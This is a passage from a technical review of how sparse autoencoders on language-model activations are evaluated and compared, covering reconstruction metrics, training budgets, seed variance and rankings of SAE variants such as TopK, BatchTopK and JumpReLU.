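The most likely explanation is that the explained variance leaves out the average error and the NMSE includes it. The novel part would then resemble the second set of reconstructions in the example. It would follow the changes from one activation to the next but be far from the activations themselves, because the predictive part contains most of what stays constant. The predictive part has the opposite pattern, with an NMSE of 0.53 and an explained variance of just 0.11. This explanation is consistent with the paper, which describes NMSE as capturing the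 average reconstruction, which a slowly changing signal can dominate, and variance as capturing changes "per dimension and timestamp".

That account is in words, and the passage gives no formula for either score, so the explanation remains an inference. The evaluation code in the authors' TemporalFeatureAnalysis repository would be the definitive source.

The inference also doesn't explain why the NMSE is as high as 4.03. The complete TFA model has an NMSE of 0.139 and an explained variance of 0.73 on stories. Measured against the mean, its NMSE would be at least 1 − 0.73 = 0.27, so the paper probably uses a larger baseline, such as the average squared length of the activations. With that baseline, an NMSE of 4.03 would make the typical error about twice as long as the activation, which is only possible if the novel part is at least as long as the activation. But in the same table, the novel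 part accounts for only 23.5% of the reconstruction's norm (its length). Perhaps the paper averaged per-token ratios and a few tokens had extreme values, or it used a different baseline when scoring the parts separately.

The 4.03 is therefore not comparable to the NMSE of a complete SAE, and the 0.64 does not mean that the novel part alone could replace the activation.

### Cross-entropy degradation and loss recovered

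NMSE and explained variance measure the size of an error but not its direction, and the language model may be much more sensitive to errors in some directions than in others. *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological* tested this by replacing activations with SAE reconstructions or with random points at the same distance from the original. At every layer, the SAE reconstructions changed the model's predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, and shrinkage did not cause the difference. Researchers therefore also measure the effect on predictions directly.

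They do this with cross-entropy, the usual training loss of a language model. For each token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A researcher first runs the model normally and records the average cross-entropy, H_orig. The researcher then runs it on the same text, replaces the activations at one layer with their reconstructions, lets the later layers continue from there, and records the new average, H*. The cross-entropy degradation is the difference:

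cross-entropy degradation = H* − H_orig

Subtracting H_orig is necessary because the model can't predict text perfectly even with its own activations. Gao and colleagues call this difference "delta cross-entropy". They also measure the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the model's full set of next-token probabilities before and after the replacement. The two measures can differ when the replacement improves some predictions and worsens others, because these changes partly cancel in the cross-entropy degradation, whereas the KL divergence for a token is never negative and rises above zero with any change.

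A degradation of 0.2 is hard to judge in isolation, so many papers put it on a scale. They run the model a third time with the activations set to zero, which is called zero ablation, and record the loss H_0. Brzozowski and Chung give the resulting score, usually called loss recovered, as

loss recovered = (H* − H_0) / (H_orig − H_0)

It is 1 if the reconstructions leave the loss unchanged and 0 if they are as harmful as zeros.

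Replacing residual stream activations with zeros greatly increases the loss, because it removes everything the earlier layers computed. H_0 is then so high that even a poor reconstruction recovers most of the loss. For example, if H_orig is 3, H* is 3.2 and H_0 is 13, the loss recovered is 98%. An SAE that increases the loss by twice as much, to an H* of 3.4, still scores 96%.

Gao and colleagues' largest SAE scored 98.2% on this measure, even though inserting it into GPT-4 raised the loss to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the compute. They therefore prefer the compute comparison. But using it requires knowing how the loss of similar language models falls with training compute, which is seldom possible outside the company that trained them.

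A simpler alternative is to replace the activations with their mean instead of with zeros. *How to Better Report Sparse Autoencoder Performance* uses this baseline to scale the "performance hit" and describes it as conceptually very close to zero ablation, but the numerical difference can be large. If mean ablation gave a loss of 8 in the example above, the first SAE's score would be 96% instead of 98%, doubling its shortfall from 100%. Scores also aren't comparable between parts of the model. Zeroing the output of one MLP layer removes a single addition to the residual stream, so it usually does much less damage than zeroing the stream itself. The same increase in loss therefore gives a lower score for the MLP layer. Reporting the raw losses avoids both problems and lets readers compute any version of the score.

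Lower squared error usually goes with less degradation in the language model's loss. When Gao and colleagues held L0 fixed and changed only the dictionary size, the two followed a clean power law. The relationship did not hold in some cases, such as when they changed k in an SAE that was already trained. At the same squared error, TopK SAEs on GPT-2 Small also affected the model's loss less than SAEs with other activation functions did. Squared error can therefore rank different sizes of one variant fairly reliably, but it is less reliable for comparing SAEs with different encoders.

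### Tokens and coordinates that dominate a score

Because the usual formulas add up squared errors before dividing, long activations count for more than short ones. Input normalisation changes this. Before training or measuring any error, Gao and colleagues subtract from each activation the average of its own coordinates and then scale it to length 1. (This average is a single number for each token. It isn't the mean activation μ, which is a vector averaged over tokens and is still needed for the baseline.)

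An NMSE measured on normalised activations can't be compared with one measured on the originals, unless the researcher scaled every activation by the same factor, which cancels out. If two tokens have activations of lengths 100 and 10, with squared errors of 100 and 50, the NMSE against zero is 150/10,100, or about 0.015, because the long activation dominates both sums. Scaling each activation to length 1, and its reconstruction by the same factor, changes the squared errors to 0.01 and 0.5 and the NMSE to 0.255, although the reconstructions are equally good.

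A single very large coordinate can have a similar effect within an activation. Suppose one of an activation's 1,001 coordinates is 50 on half the tokens and 150 on the other half, and the remaining 1,000 each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. An SAE that reproduced only the large coordinate would have an NMSE of 0.074 against zero and an explained variance of 0.71. Subtracting the mean doesn't solve this because the large coordinate also varies a lot. Averaging the explained variance of each coordinate would solve it, since the result would be about 0.001. But the residual stream has no special axes, and rotating the space would change that average but not a score based on squared lengths.

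The beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token can inflate a score in the same way. Because its activation never changes, an SAE can learn to reconstruct it almost perfectly. If that activation is also much longer than the others, it increases the denominator while adding almost no error. Suppose each passage has 128 tokens, the length that Bussmann and colleagues used, including one BOS token. Suppose also that the other 127 activations each have length 1 and a squared error of 0.2, and average to zero, while the BOS activation has length 30 and no error. Including the BOS token then lowers the NMSE against zero from 0.2 to 25.4/1,027, or 0.025, and raises the explained variance from 0.8 to about 0.975. An average of per-token ratios to ‖x‖² would fall only from 0.2 to 0.198. Shorter passages inflate the score more, because the BOS token makes up a larger share of their tokens.

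The choice of test text affects the baseline too. The complete TFA model has an NMSE of 0.139 on both stories and web text, but its explained variance is 0.73 on stories and 0.79 on web text. If the NMSE uses zero as its baseline, the difference could arise because the mean makes up a larger part of the activations on stories.

### What a report has to state

A reader can compare a reconstruction score with another paper's only if both report the following:

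- The formula, including the baseline, whether the numerator leaves out the average error, and whether the averaging comes before or after the division.
- Whether the activations were normalised, and whether the error was measured before or after undoing the normalisation.
- The test text, the passage length, the tokens left out (especially the beginning-of-sequence token), and the sample used to compute μ.
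- The language model, the layer, and the place in the layer from which the activations came.
- The dictionary size and the L0 measured on the same tokens as the error.
- For loss recovered, the type of ablation and all three losses.

Publishing E‖x − x̂‖², E‖x‖², μ and the average error is safer than publishing one score, because readers can use them to calculate every ratio-of-averages score listed here. Per-token scores require the individual errors and distances.

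Rerunning the SAEs through one evaluation program removes most of the uncertainty about how metrics are defined, but other sources of error can remain. SAE Bench's *A framework for evaluating sparse autoencoders* recommends training new SAEs at several sparsities, with an L0 of roughly 20 to 200, alongside directly comparable baselines. It also recommends using the same batch size for every SAE, because changing it slightly alters the results of some evaluations.

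## Setting the training budget and matching conditions

Two SAEs scored with the same formula on the same text can still get different scores for reasons unrelated to their encoders. One may have trained on ten times as many tokens, or with a learning rate that suited it better. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 SAEs of seven kinds on 500 million tokens each, half as many as Bussmann and colleagues used and ten times as many as Brzozowski and Chung used in their main experiments.

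| Study | Language model and layer | Training tokens | Dictionary size | Other settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, largest SAE | GPT-4, five-sixths of the way through | 40 billion | 16 million | Passages of 64 tokens |
| Gao and colleagues, ReLU baselines | GPT-2 Small, layer 8 | 8 passes over 6.4 billion | Several, including 32,768 | Batch of 131,072 tokens; four learning rates from 0.00005 to 0.0004 |
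| Bussmann and colleagues | GPT-2 Small, layer 8; Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 1 billion, OpenWebText | 3,072 to 24,576 (GPT-2); 16,384 (Gemma) | Batch of 4,096; learning rate 0.0003; passages of at most 128 tokens |
| *Priors in Time* | Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 1 billion, the Pile | Not in the training appendix | Learning rate 0.001, falling to 0.0009; unit expected norm; one H100 GPU |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, layer 12; Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 500 million | About 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 | L0 from 20 to 1,000 |
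| Brzozowski and Chung | Gemma 2 2B, layer 12; Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 50 million, the Pile; a check at 500 million | About 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 | Batch of 2,048; learning rate 0.0003; one H100 GPU |

(*Priors in Time* gives layer 15 for Gemma in its main text but layer 12 in its training appendix. The table uses 12, which another of its appendices repeats.)

### The language model, the layer and the text

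Activations are harder to reconstruct in some language models than in others. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs with k = 32 on a series of models that share GPT-4's design but differ in size, and found that SAEs needed more latents to reach the same error on larger models. The error on GPT-2 Small is therefore a poor guide to the error on Gemma 2 2B. Rankings of SAE variants seem to carry over better than the errors themselves. Karvonen and colleagues found consistent trends in reconstruction on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, although several of their other tests gave quite different patterns on the two models.

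Training minimises the average error over the training text, so it favours latents for whatever is common in that text. Brzozowski and Chung trained on the Pile, a varied collection of texts, but measured the error on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, so their scores also reflect the difference between the two.

Passage length also affects reconstruction error, because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. Gao and colleagues used passages of 64 tokens and Bussmann and colleagues used passages of at most 128, so their errors are probably lower than similar SAEs would have on long documents.

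### Tokens, dictionary size and sparsity

More training tokens lower the error until the SAE converges, after which further training hardly changes it. How many tokens this takes depends on the dictionary. A TopK latent learns mainly from the tokens on which it is active, so with T training tokens and a dictionary of m latents, the average latent has

T × L0 / m

tokens to learn from. In the experiments of Bussmann and colleagues with 12,288 latents and k = 32, this comes to about 2.6 million. Brzozowski and Chung also trained TopK SAEs with about 65,000 latents and k = 20 on 50 million tokens, which gives the average latent about 15,000. Rare latents get far fewer. A latent that should be active on one token in a million would have only 50 examples in the whole run.

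Matching L0 is harder for variants that control sparsity through λ. *Jumping Ahead* used whichever JumpReLU SAEs in a sweep came closest to the desired L0. Bussmann and colleagues criticise this for comparing SAEs with significantly different sparsity, and they tuned λ to match L0 instead. In *Priors in Time*, the ReLU SAEs had a slightly higher L0 than almost all the others. This should have lowered their error, so it can't explain why they had the highest error of the three standard variants.

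### Batch size and learning rate

The batch size determines how many times the SAE's parameters change during a run. A billion tokens in batches of 4,096 give about 244,000 updates, and 50 million tokens in batches of 2,048 give about 24,000. Gao and colleagues used batches of 131,072 tokens to divide the work among many processors. At that size, a billion tokens would give about 7,600 updates. They found that batch size substantially affected the error when they trained to a compute budget, but hardly affected the error at convergence if they adjusted the other settings for the batch size.

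A learning rate that is too high keeps the SAE from converging, and one that is too low leaves it undertrained when the tokens run out. Gao and colleagues found that the highest workable rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the dictionary size, so it falls to a quarter when the dictionary is 16 times as large. They also found that the best rate was about four times lower for training to convergence than for training to a compute budget.

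A single learning rate therefore won't suit every SAE in a comparison equally well. Bussmann and colleagues used 0.0003 throughout, although their GPT-2 dictionaries varied eightfold in size. By the square-root rule, that range would change the highest workable rate by a factor of 2.8. Using one rate is more likely to distort the trend across dictionary sizes than the gap between TopK and BatchTopK at one size, unless the two encoders work best at different rates.

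Schedules can also take up much of a short run. Brzozowski and Chung raised the sparsity penalty gradually over the first 5,000 updates, which is about a fifth of a 50-million-token run. The same warm-up would take up about 2% of a run ten times as long.

### Normalisation and dead latents

Rescaling the activations changes the effect of a given λ in a ReLU SAE. If every activation and every latent's value doubles, the squared error quadruples but the L1 penalty only doubles, so researchers must double λ to keep the same balance. *Priors in Time* divides all activations by a common factor so that their expected length is 1, which puts different SAEs on the same scale and reduces the need to tune λ.

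Gao and colleagues scaled each activation to length 1, so all tokens have equal weight in training. They believe one of the main effects is to reduce the influence of the first tokens in a passage. An SAE trained this way may score worse on unnormalised activations than one trained on them directly, because it was trained to minimise a different average error.

A short budget can also leave more latents dead. In SAEs with 2 million latents on GPT-2 Small, Gao and colleagues saw the number of dead latents spike early and then generally decline over training when they used AuxK, parallel initialisation or both. A run that stops early may therefore end with dead latents that longer training would have revived. The usual test for a dead latent also takes 10 million tokens, which is 1% of a billion-token run but 20% of a 50-million-token run. AuxK can't act on a latent until the test has flagged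 it.

Brzozowski and Chung's aligned training keeps the inner product of each latent's encoder and decoder directions equal to 1 throughout training. With dictionaries of about 4,000 latents, roughly 20% of the latents in their standard ReLU SAEs were dead, but almost none were dead with aligned training. Some of its advantage in reconstruction may therefore come from having more working latents, which resampling or another remedy might also give a standard SAE.

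### How error falls with dictionary size and k

Gao and colleagues fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the error from the size of the SAE, to TopK SAEs trained to convergence on GPT-4. With m for the dictionary size, it is

L(m, k) = exp(α + β_k ln k + β_m ln m + γ ln k ln m) + exp(ζ + η ln k)

where α = −0.50, β_k = 0.26, β_m = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. L is the NMSE against the mean, computed on activations scaled to length 1. The first part shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second part, the irreducible error, depends only on k.

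For k = 32, ln k is about 3.47. The first part is then proportional to m raised to the power −0.163, and the irreducible error is 0.20. The formula gives these values for three SAEs:

| Dictionary size | k | Error that shrinks with size | Irreducible error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 32 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 1,048,576 | 32 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 131,072 | 128 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.34 |

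Making the dictionary eight times as large lowers the error from 0.42 to 0.36. Using four times as many active latents instead lowers it to 0.34. To match that at k = 32, an SAE would need roughly 2.4 million latents, almost 19 times as many as in the first row. A modest difference in L0 can thus outweigh a large difference in dictionary size. A larger dictionary also helps more at higher k because γ is negative, which makes the exponent −0.221 at k = 128 instead of −0.163.

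These figures apply to GPT-4, and the published constants are rounded. The formula also fails at high k, where reconstruction becomes trivial.

The error is "irreducible" only in the fit, since an infinitely large dictionary could in principle bring it to zero at any k. Gao and colleagues initially saw no reason for a constant term. One explanation they offer is that activations contain some unstructured noise, which an SAE can learn only very slowly as its dictionary grows. Over the range of dictionary sizes that are practical to train, such a slow decline in error would look much like a constant.

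### Training to convergence or to a compute budget

The formula describes SAEs trained to convergence. Training this long shows the lowest error a method can reach at each dictionary size, however much compute it takes. The alternative is to find the lowest error for a given amount of compute, even if the SAE has not converged. Gao and colleagues found that this error follows a power law in compute, although the smallest SAEs deviated from it. But they call this approach "arguably unprincipled" for SAEs, because researchers train an SAE for its latents, not its reconstructions. They suggest a training budget between the compute-optimal one and the one needed for convergence.

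The number of tokens needed for convergence grew with dictionary size m, roughly as m^0.6 on GPT-2 Small and m^0.65 on GPT-4. A dictionary 16 times as large would therefore need five to six times as many tokens. Each token would also take about 16 times as much computation, so total computation would rise 84- to 97-fold, not counting savings from code that exploits sparsity. The 16-million-latent SAE had not converged even after 40 billion tokens, so Gao and colleagues left it out of their series of converged SAEs.

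Karvonen and colleagues trained all their SAEs on the same number of tokens, regardless of dictionary size. By the convergence rule, the largest dictionaries would have needed five to six times as many tokens as the smallest to be equally close to convergence. The results therefore probably understate how much a larger dictionary can reduce the error. Comparisons between different encoders with the same dictionary size are fairer, as long as the encoders converge at similar speeds.

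### How a short budget can change a ranking

SAEs with different encoders can converge at different speeds. When Gao and colleagues removed the encoder bias from a TopK SAE, it converged to the same error, but slightly more slowly, which they suspected was partly due to the learning rate. If they had stopped training both versions early, the bias would have appeared to improve reconstruction.

A short budget can also reverse a ranking. Suppose that T is the number of training tokens in units of 50 million, and that two made-up SAEs have these errors:

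SAE A: 0.20 + 0.02/T

SAE B: 0.18 + 0.06/T

After 50 million tokens, A is ahead with 0.22 against 0.24. They are tied at 100 million, and at 500 million B is ahead with 0.186 against 0.202. If A had trained on 500 million tokens and B on only 50 million, A would appear to be ahead by 0.038, although B is the better design.

Karvonen and colleagues evaluated TopK and ReLU SAEs with about 16,000 latents after 5, 15, 50, 150 and 500 million tokens. On many metrics, the SAEs had reached most of their final performance by 50 million tokens and improved slowly after that. A budget of 50 million tokens is therefore reasonable for detecting large differences at that dictionary size. It is less reliable for ranking close competitors, because the remaining improvement could exceed the gap between them. Karvonen and colleagues also caution that small numerical gains may bring large qualitative ones,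 and that larger dictionaries may justify more training.

Brzozowski and Chung first ran their experiment at 50 million tokens, where they could train an SAE in about 13 minutes. They then repeated it at 500 million tokens on Gemma 2 2B with about 65,000 latents. Aligned training still reconstructed activations better than their standard baseline, so the advantage it had at 50 million tokens did not disappear with the larger budget. It also reconstructed better than the published SAEBench SAEs, but the comparison with their own baseline is more informative because it controls for the rest of the training recipe.

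Downloaded SAEs come with whatever training budget and settings their makers chose. *Priors in Time* trained all its SAEs from scratch because it found that results from off-the-shelf SAEs were "wildly inconsistent" depending on their source. It also trained SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B, but ran the experiments before these had finished training. The paper presents the Llama results only as an impression of whether the qualitative trends generalise, so they can't support a ranking by reconstruction error.

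### Variation between random seeds

Training starts from random parameters, so two runs of the same recipe produce different SAEs. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 with 16,384 latents and k = 64, changing only the random seed. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if the decoder directions of that latent and one in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most latents reappeared in nearly every run, while a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

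Stable latents contribute much more to reconstruction than unstable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues set some latents to zero and measured how much the explained variance fell. Unstable latents were active less than half as often as stable ones, so the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one to make the test fair. Removing the unstable latents still lowered explained variance only slightly, while removing the stable ones lowered it much more. The researchers also built new SAEs from the most reproducible latents of many runs. After brief further training, these SAEs reached almost the same explained variance as ordinary ones.

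This suggests that a change of seed affects the dictionary more than the error. The evidence is indirect because removing latents from one SAE isn't the same as comparing the total error of many. Even a small spread between seeds matters when the variants have similar errors. In *Priors in Time*, the NMSEs of TopK and BatchTopK differ by only a few thousandths. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 0.002 between seeds and a researcher trains three SAEs of each variant. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of about 0.0016, so a gap of 0.003 could be due to chance. Training at several values of k also helps, because a gap that recurs in separate runs at every k is less likely to be noise.

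Evaluations can also add noise. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reran SAEBench's tests with new seeds on one SAE from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. The average scores were within 0.012 of the published ones on every metric but one, which differed by 0.042. These tests measure how useful the latents are. Reconstruction error is averaged over many tokens, so it should vary less if the sample is large.

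### A checklist for a fair comparison

- Every variant should train on the same tokens from the same layer, with the same activation normalisation. Reporting the error at several checkpoints shows whether the SAEs have converged, or at least whether the gap between them has stopped changing.
- L0 should come from the tokens used to measure the error, not from k or a target. For ReLU and JumpReLU, matching it usually requires interpolation.
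- Dictionary sizes should be equal, and so should the effort to prevent dead latents. The report should give the number of working latents as well as the nominal size.
- Parameter counts and compute per token should be similar, or the report should state the difference. On Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions, a standard SAE with 16,384 latents has about 75.5 million parameters. JumpReLU adds one threshold per latent, which is negligible, but TFA's attention layer is a larger addition.
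- Baselines deserve as much tuning as the new variant. Gao and colleagues tried four learning rates for their ReLU baselines and three for their Gated ones, each with five values of λ. If only the new variant gets a search like this, its lead may just reflect the search.
- Each variant needs several seeds, with the spread reported alongside the average. If that is too expensive for every setting, a few repeated runs at one L0 at least show how large a gap has to be before it means anything.

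## Results at equal sparsity

At equal L0 on general text, ReLU SAEs reconstruct activations clearly worse than most later variants. TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs differ much less from one another, and their order varies between studies. The original ranking comes from three 2024 papers, and Karvonen and colleagues retested it in 2025 with seven kinds of SAE.

The table ranks the variants in each comparison but omits their errors, because the papers mostly plot these as curves without printing the values. The size of the gaps between variants is therefore less clear than their order.

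| Study | Language model and layer | Dictionary size | L0 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-2 Small, layer 8 | 32,768 | Several | TopK and Gated about equal, both ahead of ReLU; TopK also ahead of ProLU |
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B, layers 9, 20 and 31 | About 131,000 | Several | JumpReLU equal to TopK or slightly ahead, and ahead of Gated |
| Bussmann and colleagues | GPT-2 Small, layer 8 | 12,288 | 16, 32, 64 | BatchTopK ahead of TopK and JumpReLU |
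| Bussmann and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 16,384 | 16, 32, 64 | BatchTopK ahead of TopK; ahead of JumpReLU on NMSE, but on cross-entropy only at 16 |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | About 65,000 | Below 100 | BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing, ReLU |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | About 65,000 | 100 to 500 | Most about equal; p-annealing and ReLU behind |

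### ReLU SAEs have the highest error

Gao and colleagues found that TopK SAEs had a lower squared error than ReLU SAEs at equal L0. TopK also did better than ProLU, an encoder that Taggart proposed in 2024. Like JumpReLU, ProLU sets every pre-activation below a learned threshold to zero, but it trains the threshold with a different approximation.

When Gao and colleagues held L0 at 128 and increased the number of latents, reconstruction error fell faster for TopK SAEs than for ReLU SAEs. A comparison of small SAEs therefore understates how much worse a large ReLU SAE would be. With 131,072 latents on GPT-2 Small, TopK's lead was larger in cross-entropy degradation than in squared error.

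Karvonen and colleagues also found that at an L0 below 100, ReLU SAEs recovered less of the language model's loss than any other kind. ReLU was still behind between 100 and 500, where most of the other differences had nearly disappeared. Their score uses zero ablation as its baseline, which makes even poor reconstructions look good, so a visible gap in the score probably means a substantial gap in the raw loss. They cite Anthropic's updated April 2024 recipe for training the ReLU SAEs, so the result probably doesn't depend on weaknesses of the original 2023 recipe.

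Shrinkage explains part of ReLU's deficit, but the results for p-annealing suggest that reducing it doesn't help much by itself. This method keeps the ReLU encoder and replaces the L1 penalty with the sum of the latents' values raised to the power p, where p starts at 1 and falls toward 0 during training. A latent with the value 10 adds 10 to the penalty when p is 1, but only about 1.26 when p is 0.1. By the end of training, large values add little more to the penalty than small ones, which brings it closer to a count of active latents. Even so, p-annealing came second to last in the tests by Karvonen and colleagues.

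Dead latents may have worsened p-annealing's results. Brzozowski and Chung trained p-annealed SAEs with about 4,000 latents on Pythia-160M, and at most roughly 73% of the latents stayed alive. If the same happened in the larger p-annealed SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues tested, those SAEs had fewer working latents than their nominal size suggests.

### Gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs

Gao and colleagues describe TopK and Gated as comparable in squared error at 32,768 latents. After also considering the effect on the language model's loss, they conclude that TopK performed best overall. Their evidence that TopK outperforms Gated is therefore much weaker than their evidence that either outperforms ReLU.

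In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues added JumpReLU to the comparison. They trained SAEs on the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs at each of three layers of Gemma 2 9B. Every SAE trained on 8 billion tokens, by which point the training curves had levelled off. The main measure was cross-entropy degradation over 2,048 passages of 1,024 tokens each, excluding special tokens such as the beginning-of-sequence marker.

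At a given L0, JumpReLU consistently reconstructed activations better than Gated, and at least as well as TopK, often slightly better. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call JumpReLU a "mild improvement", partly because it is more efficient to train, needing neither an auxiliary loss nor the partial sorting that TopK requires. Their comparison seems fair to TopK. They trained the TopK SAEs with the AuxK loss, and although they selected latents with a fast approximate algorithm, they had checked that exact selection gave similar results.

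Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained two sets of Gated SAEs. One used the original Gated loss, which needs periodic resampling of dead latents and still left about 40% of the latents dead at layer 20. The other used a penalty that weights each latent by the length of its decoder column and needs no resampling. The two sets had similar sparsity–reconstruction curves, so dead latents are unlikely to be the main reason Gated SAEs fell behind.

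A small group of very active latents may contribute to the difference. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs had more latents that were active on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs. There were fewer than 80 of these latents, less than 0.06% of the dictionary, but they can take up a noticeable share of L0, since 70 of them would account for at least seven active latents on an average token. Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest that Gated SAEs might be close to the best reconstruction possible without such latents, and that a loss designed to remove them from JumpReLU could move its curve back toward Gated's. They also found that these latents tend to be harder to interpret, so JumpReLU's lead may matter less to someone who wants to avoid them.

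All the published results in *Jumping Ahead* come from one language model. Rajamanoharan and colleagues mention very similar results from preliminary experiments on the Pythia models but don't present them. Karvonen and colleagues later also found that JumpReLU beats Gated at a low L0, but they ranked TopK ahead of JumpReLU.

### BatchTopK against TopK and JumpReLU

Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK had a lower NMSE than TopK on both GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B at all three values of k. Across the dictionary sizes they tried on GPT-2 Small, they describe BatchTopK as "largely" better on NMSE and cross-entropy degradation, so there may be exceptions at some sizes.

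BatchTopK can use fewer latents on the beginning-of-sequence token, but this can explain very little of its advantage. Suppose k is 32, every passage has 128 tokens, and BatchTopK uses one latent on the first token where TopK uses 32. Spreading the 31 saved latents over the other 127 tokens raises their average from 32 to 32.24, an increase of less than 1%. Most of the gain must come from varying the number of latents between ordinary tokens, or from learning a better dictionary as a result.

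How BatchTopK compares with JumpReLU depends on the language model and the measure. On GPT-2 Small, BatchTopK had lower NMSE and less cross-entropy degradation at every sparsity level. On Gemma 2 2B, it had lower NMSE at all three values of k (16, 32 and 64) but less cross-entropy degradation only at k = 16. Bussmann and colleagues don't explain why its lower NMSE at 32 and 64 didn't come with less degradation. A larger share of BatchTopK's error may lie in directions to which Gemma is sensitive.

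Bussmann and colleagues call BatchTopK's performance "comparable" to JumpReLU's in the abstract, but write in the introduction that BatchTopK consistently outperforms JumpReLU in reconstruction, with an exception for cross-entropy. The stronger claim holds for NMSE on the two models they tested, though "comparable" more fairly describes the results on both measures. Anyone citing the paper to rank the two methods needs to give the measure and the language model.

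### Conflicting results for JumpReLU

The results from Karvonen and colleagues conflict with those on Gemma from Bussmann and colleagues, so they don't resolve the question. Karvonen and colleagues ranked BatchTopK first and JumpReLU third on loss recovered at an L0 below 100. Bussmann and colleagues found no advantage for BatchTopK in cross-entropy degradation at an L0 of 32 or 64. Both teams took activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The difference in measures can't explain the conflict, because loss recovered is cross-entropy degradation on another scale, and the two give the same ranking of SAEs when the language model, layer and test text are the same.

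The SAEs differed in size and training. Bussmann and colleagues used a smaller dictionary than Karvonen and colleagues and twice as many training tokens. At an L0 of 32, their average latent was active on about 1.95 million training tokens, compared with about 244,000 for Karvonen and colleagues. The SAEs in *Jumping Ahead* were larger but trained for longer, and their average latent would also have been active on about 1.95 million tokens at that L0. On the Gemma models, JumpReLU did relatively well when the average latent was active on more tokens. On GPT-2 Small, the average latent was active on even more tokens, but JumpReLU still did worse than BatchTopK on both measures.

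JumpReLU may also be more sensitive to the training recipe. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00007 and about 2 million updates, while both later studies used 0.0003 and about 244,000 updates. Only pre-activations within a narrow window around a JumpReLU threshold contribute to its gradient, so the threshold could need many updates to reach a good value.

The best width for that window depends on the scale of the activations. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that 0.001 worked well when they scaled the activations to a mean squared length of 1. Bussmann and colleagues used the same width but don't mention scaling their activations. If their activations were much larger, fewer pre-activations would have fallen within the window, and the thresholds would have received a noisier training signal. This would have put JumpReLU at a disadvantage to TopK and BatchTopK, which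 don't learn thresholds in this way.

### How aligned training changes the results

Brzozowski and Chung's aligned training requires only that e · d = 1 for every latent, where e is the latent's encoder direction and d is its decoder direction. It does not change the activation function.

They justify this with the simplest possible SAE, which has one latent, no biases and a single activation x to reconstruct. If the latent is active, its value is e · x, so a perfect reconstruction requires

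x = (e · x) d

So x is a multiple of d, say x = cd. Substituting cd for x gives cd = c(e · d)d, so e · d must equal 1.

In a full SAE, aligned training gives each latent a free vector a, which training can change without restriction, and calculates the encoder direction from it:

e = a + [(1 − a · d) / ‖d‖²] d

For example, if d = (2, 0) and a = (0.1, 0.3), then a · d = 0.2 and the factor in brackets is 0.8/4 = 0.2. The encoder direction is therefore (0.5, 0.3), and its inner product with d is 1. The calculation adds no parameters or settings.

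Aligned training improved reconstruction for ReLU on both Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, at all three dictionary sizes (about 4,000 to 65,000 latents) and all four penalties that Brzozowski and Chung tried. For TopK and BatchTopK, they report the improvement in what they call the low-sparsity regime, which probably means a low L0, since elsewhere they describe an L0 of up to 110 as "very low sparsity". Their main example is a Gemma dictionary of about 65,000 latents, and they describe the results at other sizes as consistent with it.

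Aligned training can therefore improve all three encoders, though the evidence covers a wider range of sparsities for ReLU than for TopK and BatchTopK. It also reduced the number of dead latents to near zero in all three, but that can't fully explain the better reconstructions. Brzozowski and Chung also tried weight tying, which makes the encoder matrix the transpose of the decoder matrix. Weight tying reduced the number of dead latents but made reconstruction worse.

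A three-dimensional example shows one reason the encoder benefits from having its own directions. Suppose a dictionary contains d₁ = (1, 0, 0), d₂ = (0.8, 0.6, 0) and d₃ = (0, 0, 1), and the activation is (4, 0, 1). The best code gives d₁ the value 4 and d₃ the value 1. If the encoder has the same directions as the decoder, the scores for d₁, d₂ and d₃ are 4, 3.2 and 1. A TopK SAE with k = 2 then keeps d₁ and d₂, which counts much of the activation twice and misses the third coordinate, for a squared error of 11.24. Suppose instead that the encoder direction for d₂ is (0, 5/3, 0). Its inner product with d₂ is still 1, as aligned training requires, but its score on this activation is 0. The SAE therefore selects d₁ and d₃, and the reconstruction is exact.

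In a test on Pythia-160M with about 4,000 latents and three random seeds, combining aligned training with p-annealing explained more variance than p-annealing alone at most sparsity levels. P-annealing alone did slightly better on loss recovered at the highest sparsity levels.

These experiments show that a variant's curve depends on more than its activation function. But Brzozowski and Chung mainly compare each variant with a standard version of itself, so the gains they report don't show how TopK compares with BatchTopK.

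### The cost of nested dictionaries

A Matryoshka SAE contains several dictionaries nested inside one another, like the Russian dolls. The team behind BatchTopK proposed it in December 2024. The first few thousand latents form the smallest dictionary, the next dictionary adds more latents to these, and the largest contains them all. During training, each dictionary has to reconstruct the activation without help from the latents outside it:

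loss = Σ_w ‖x − x̂_w‖²

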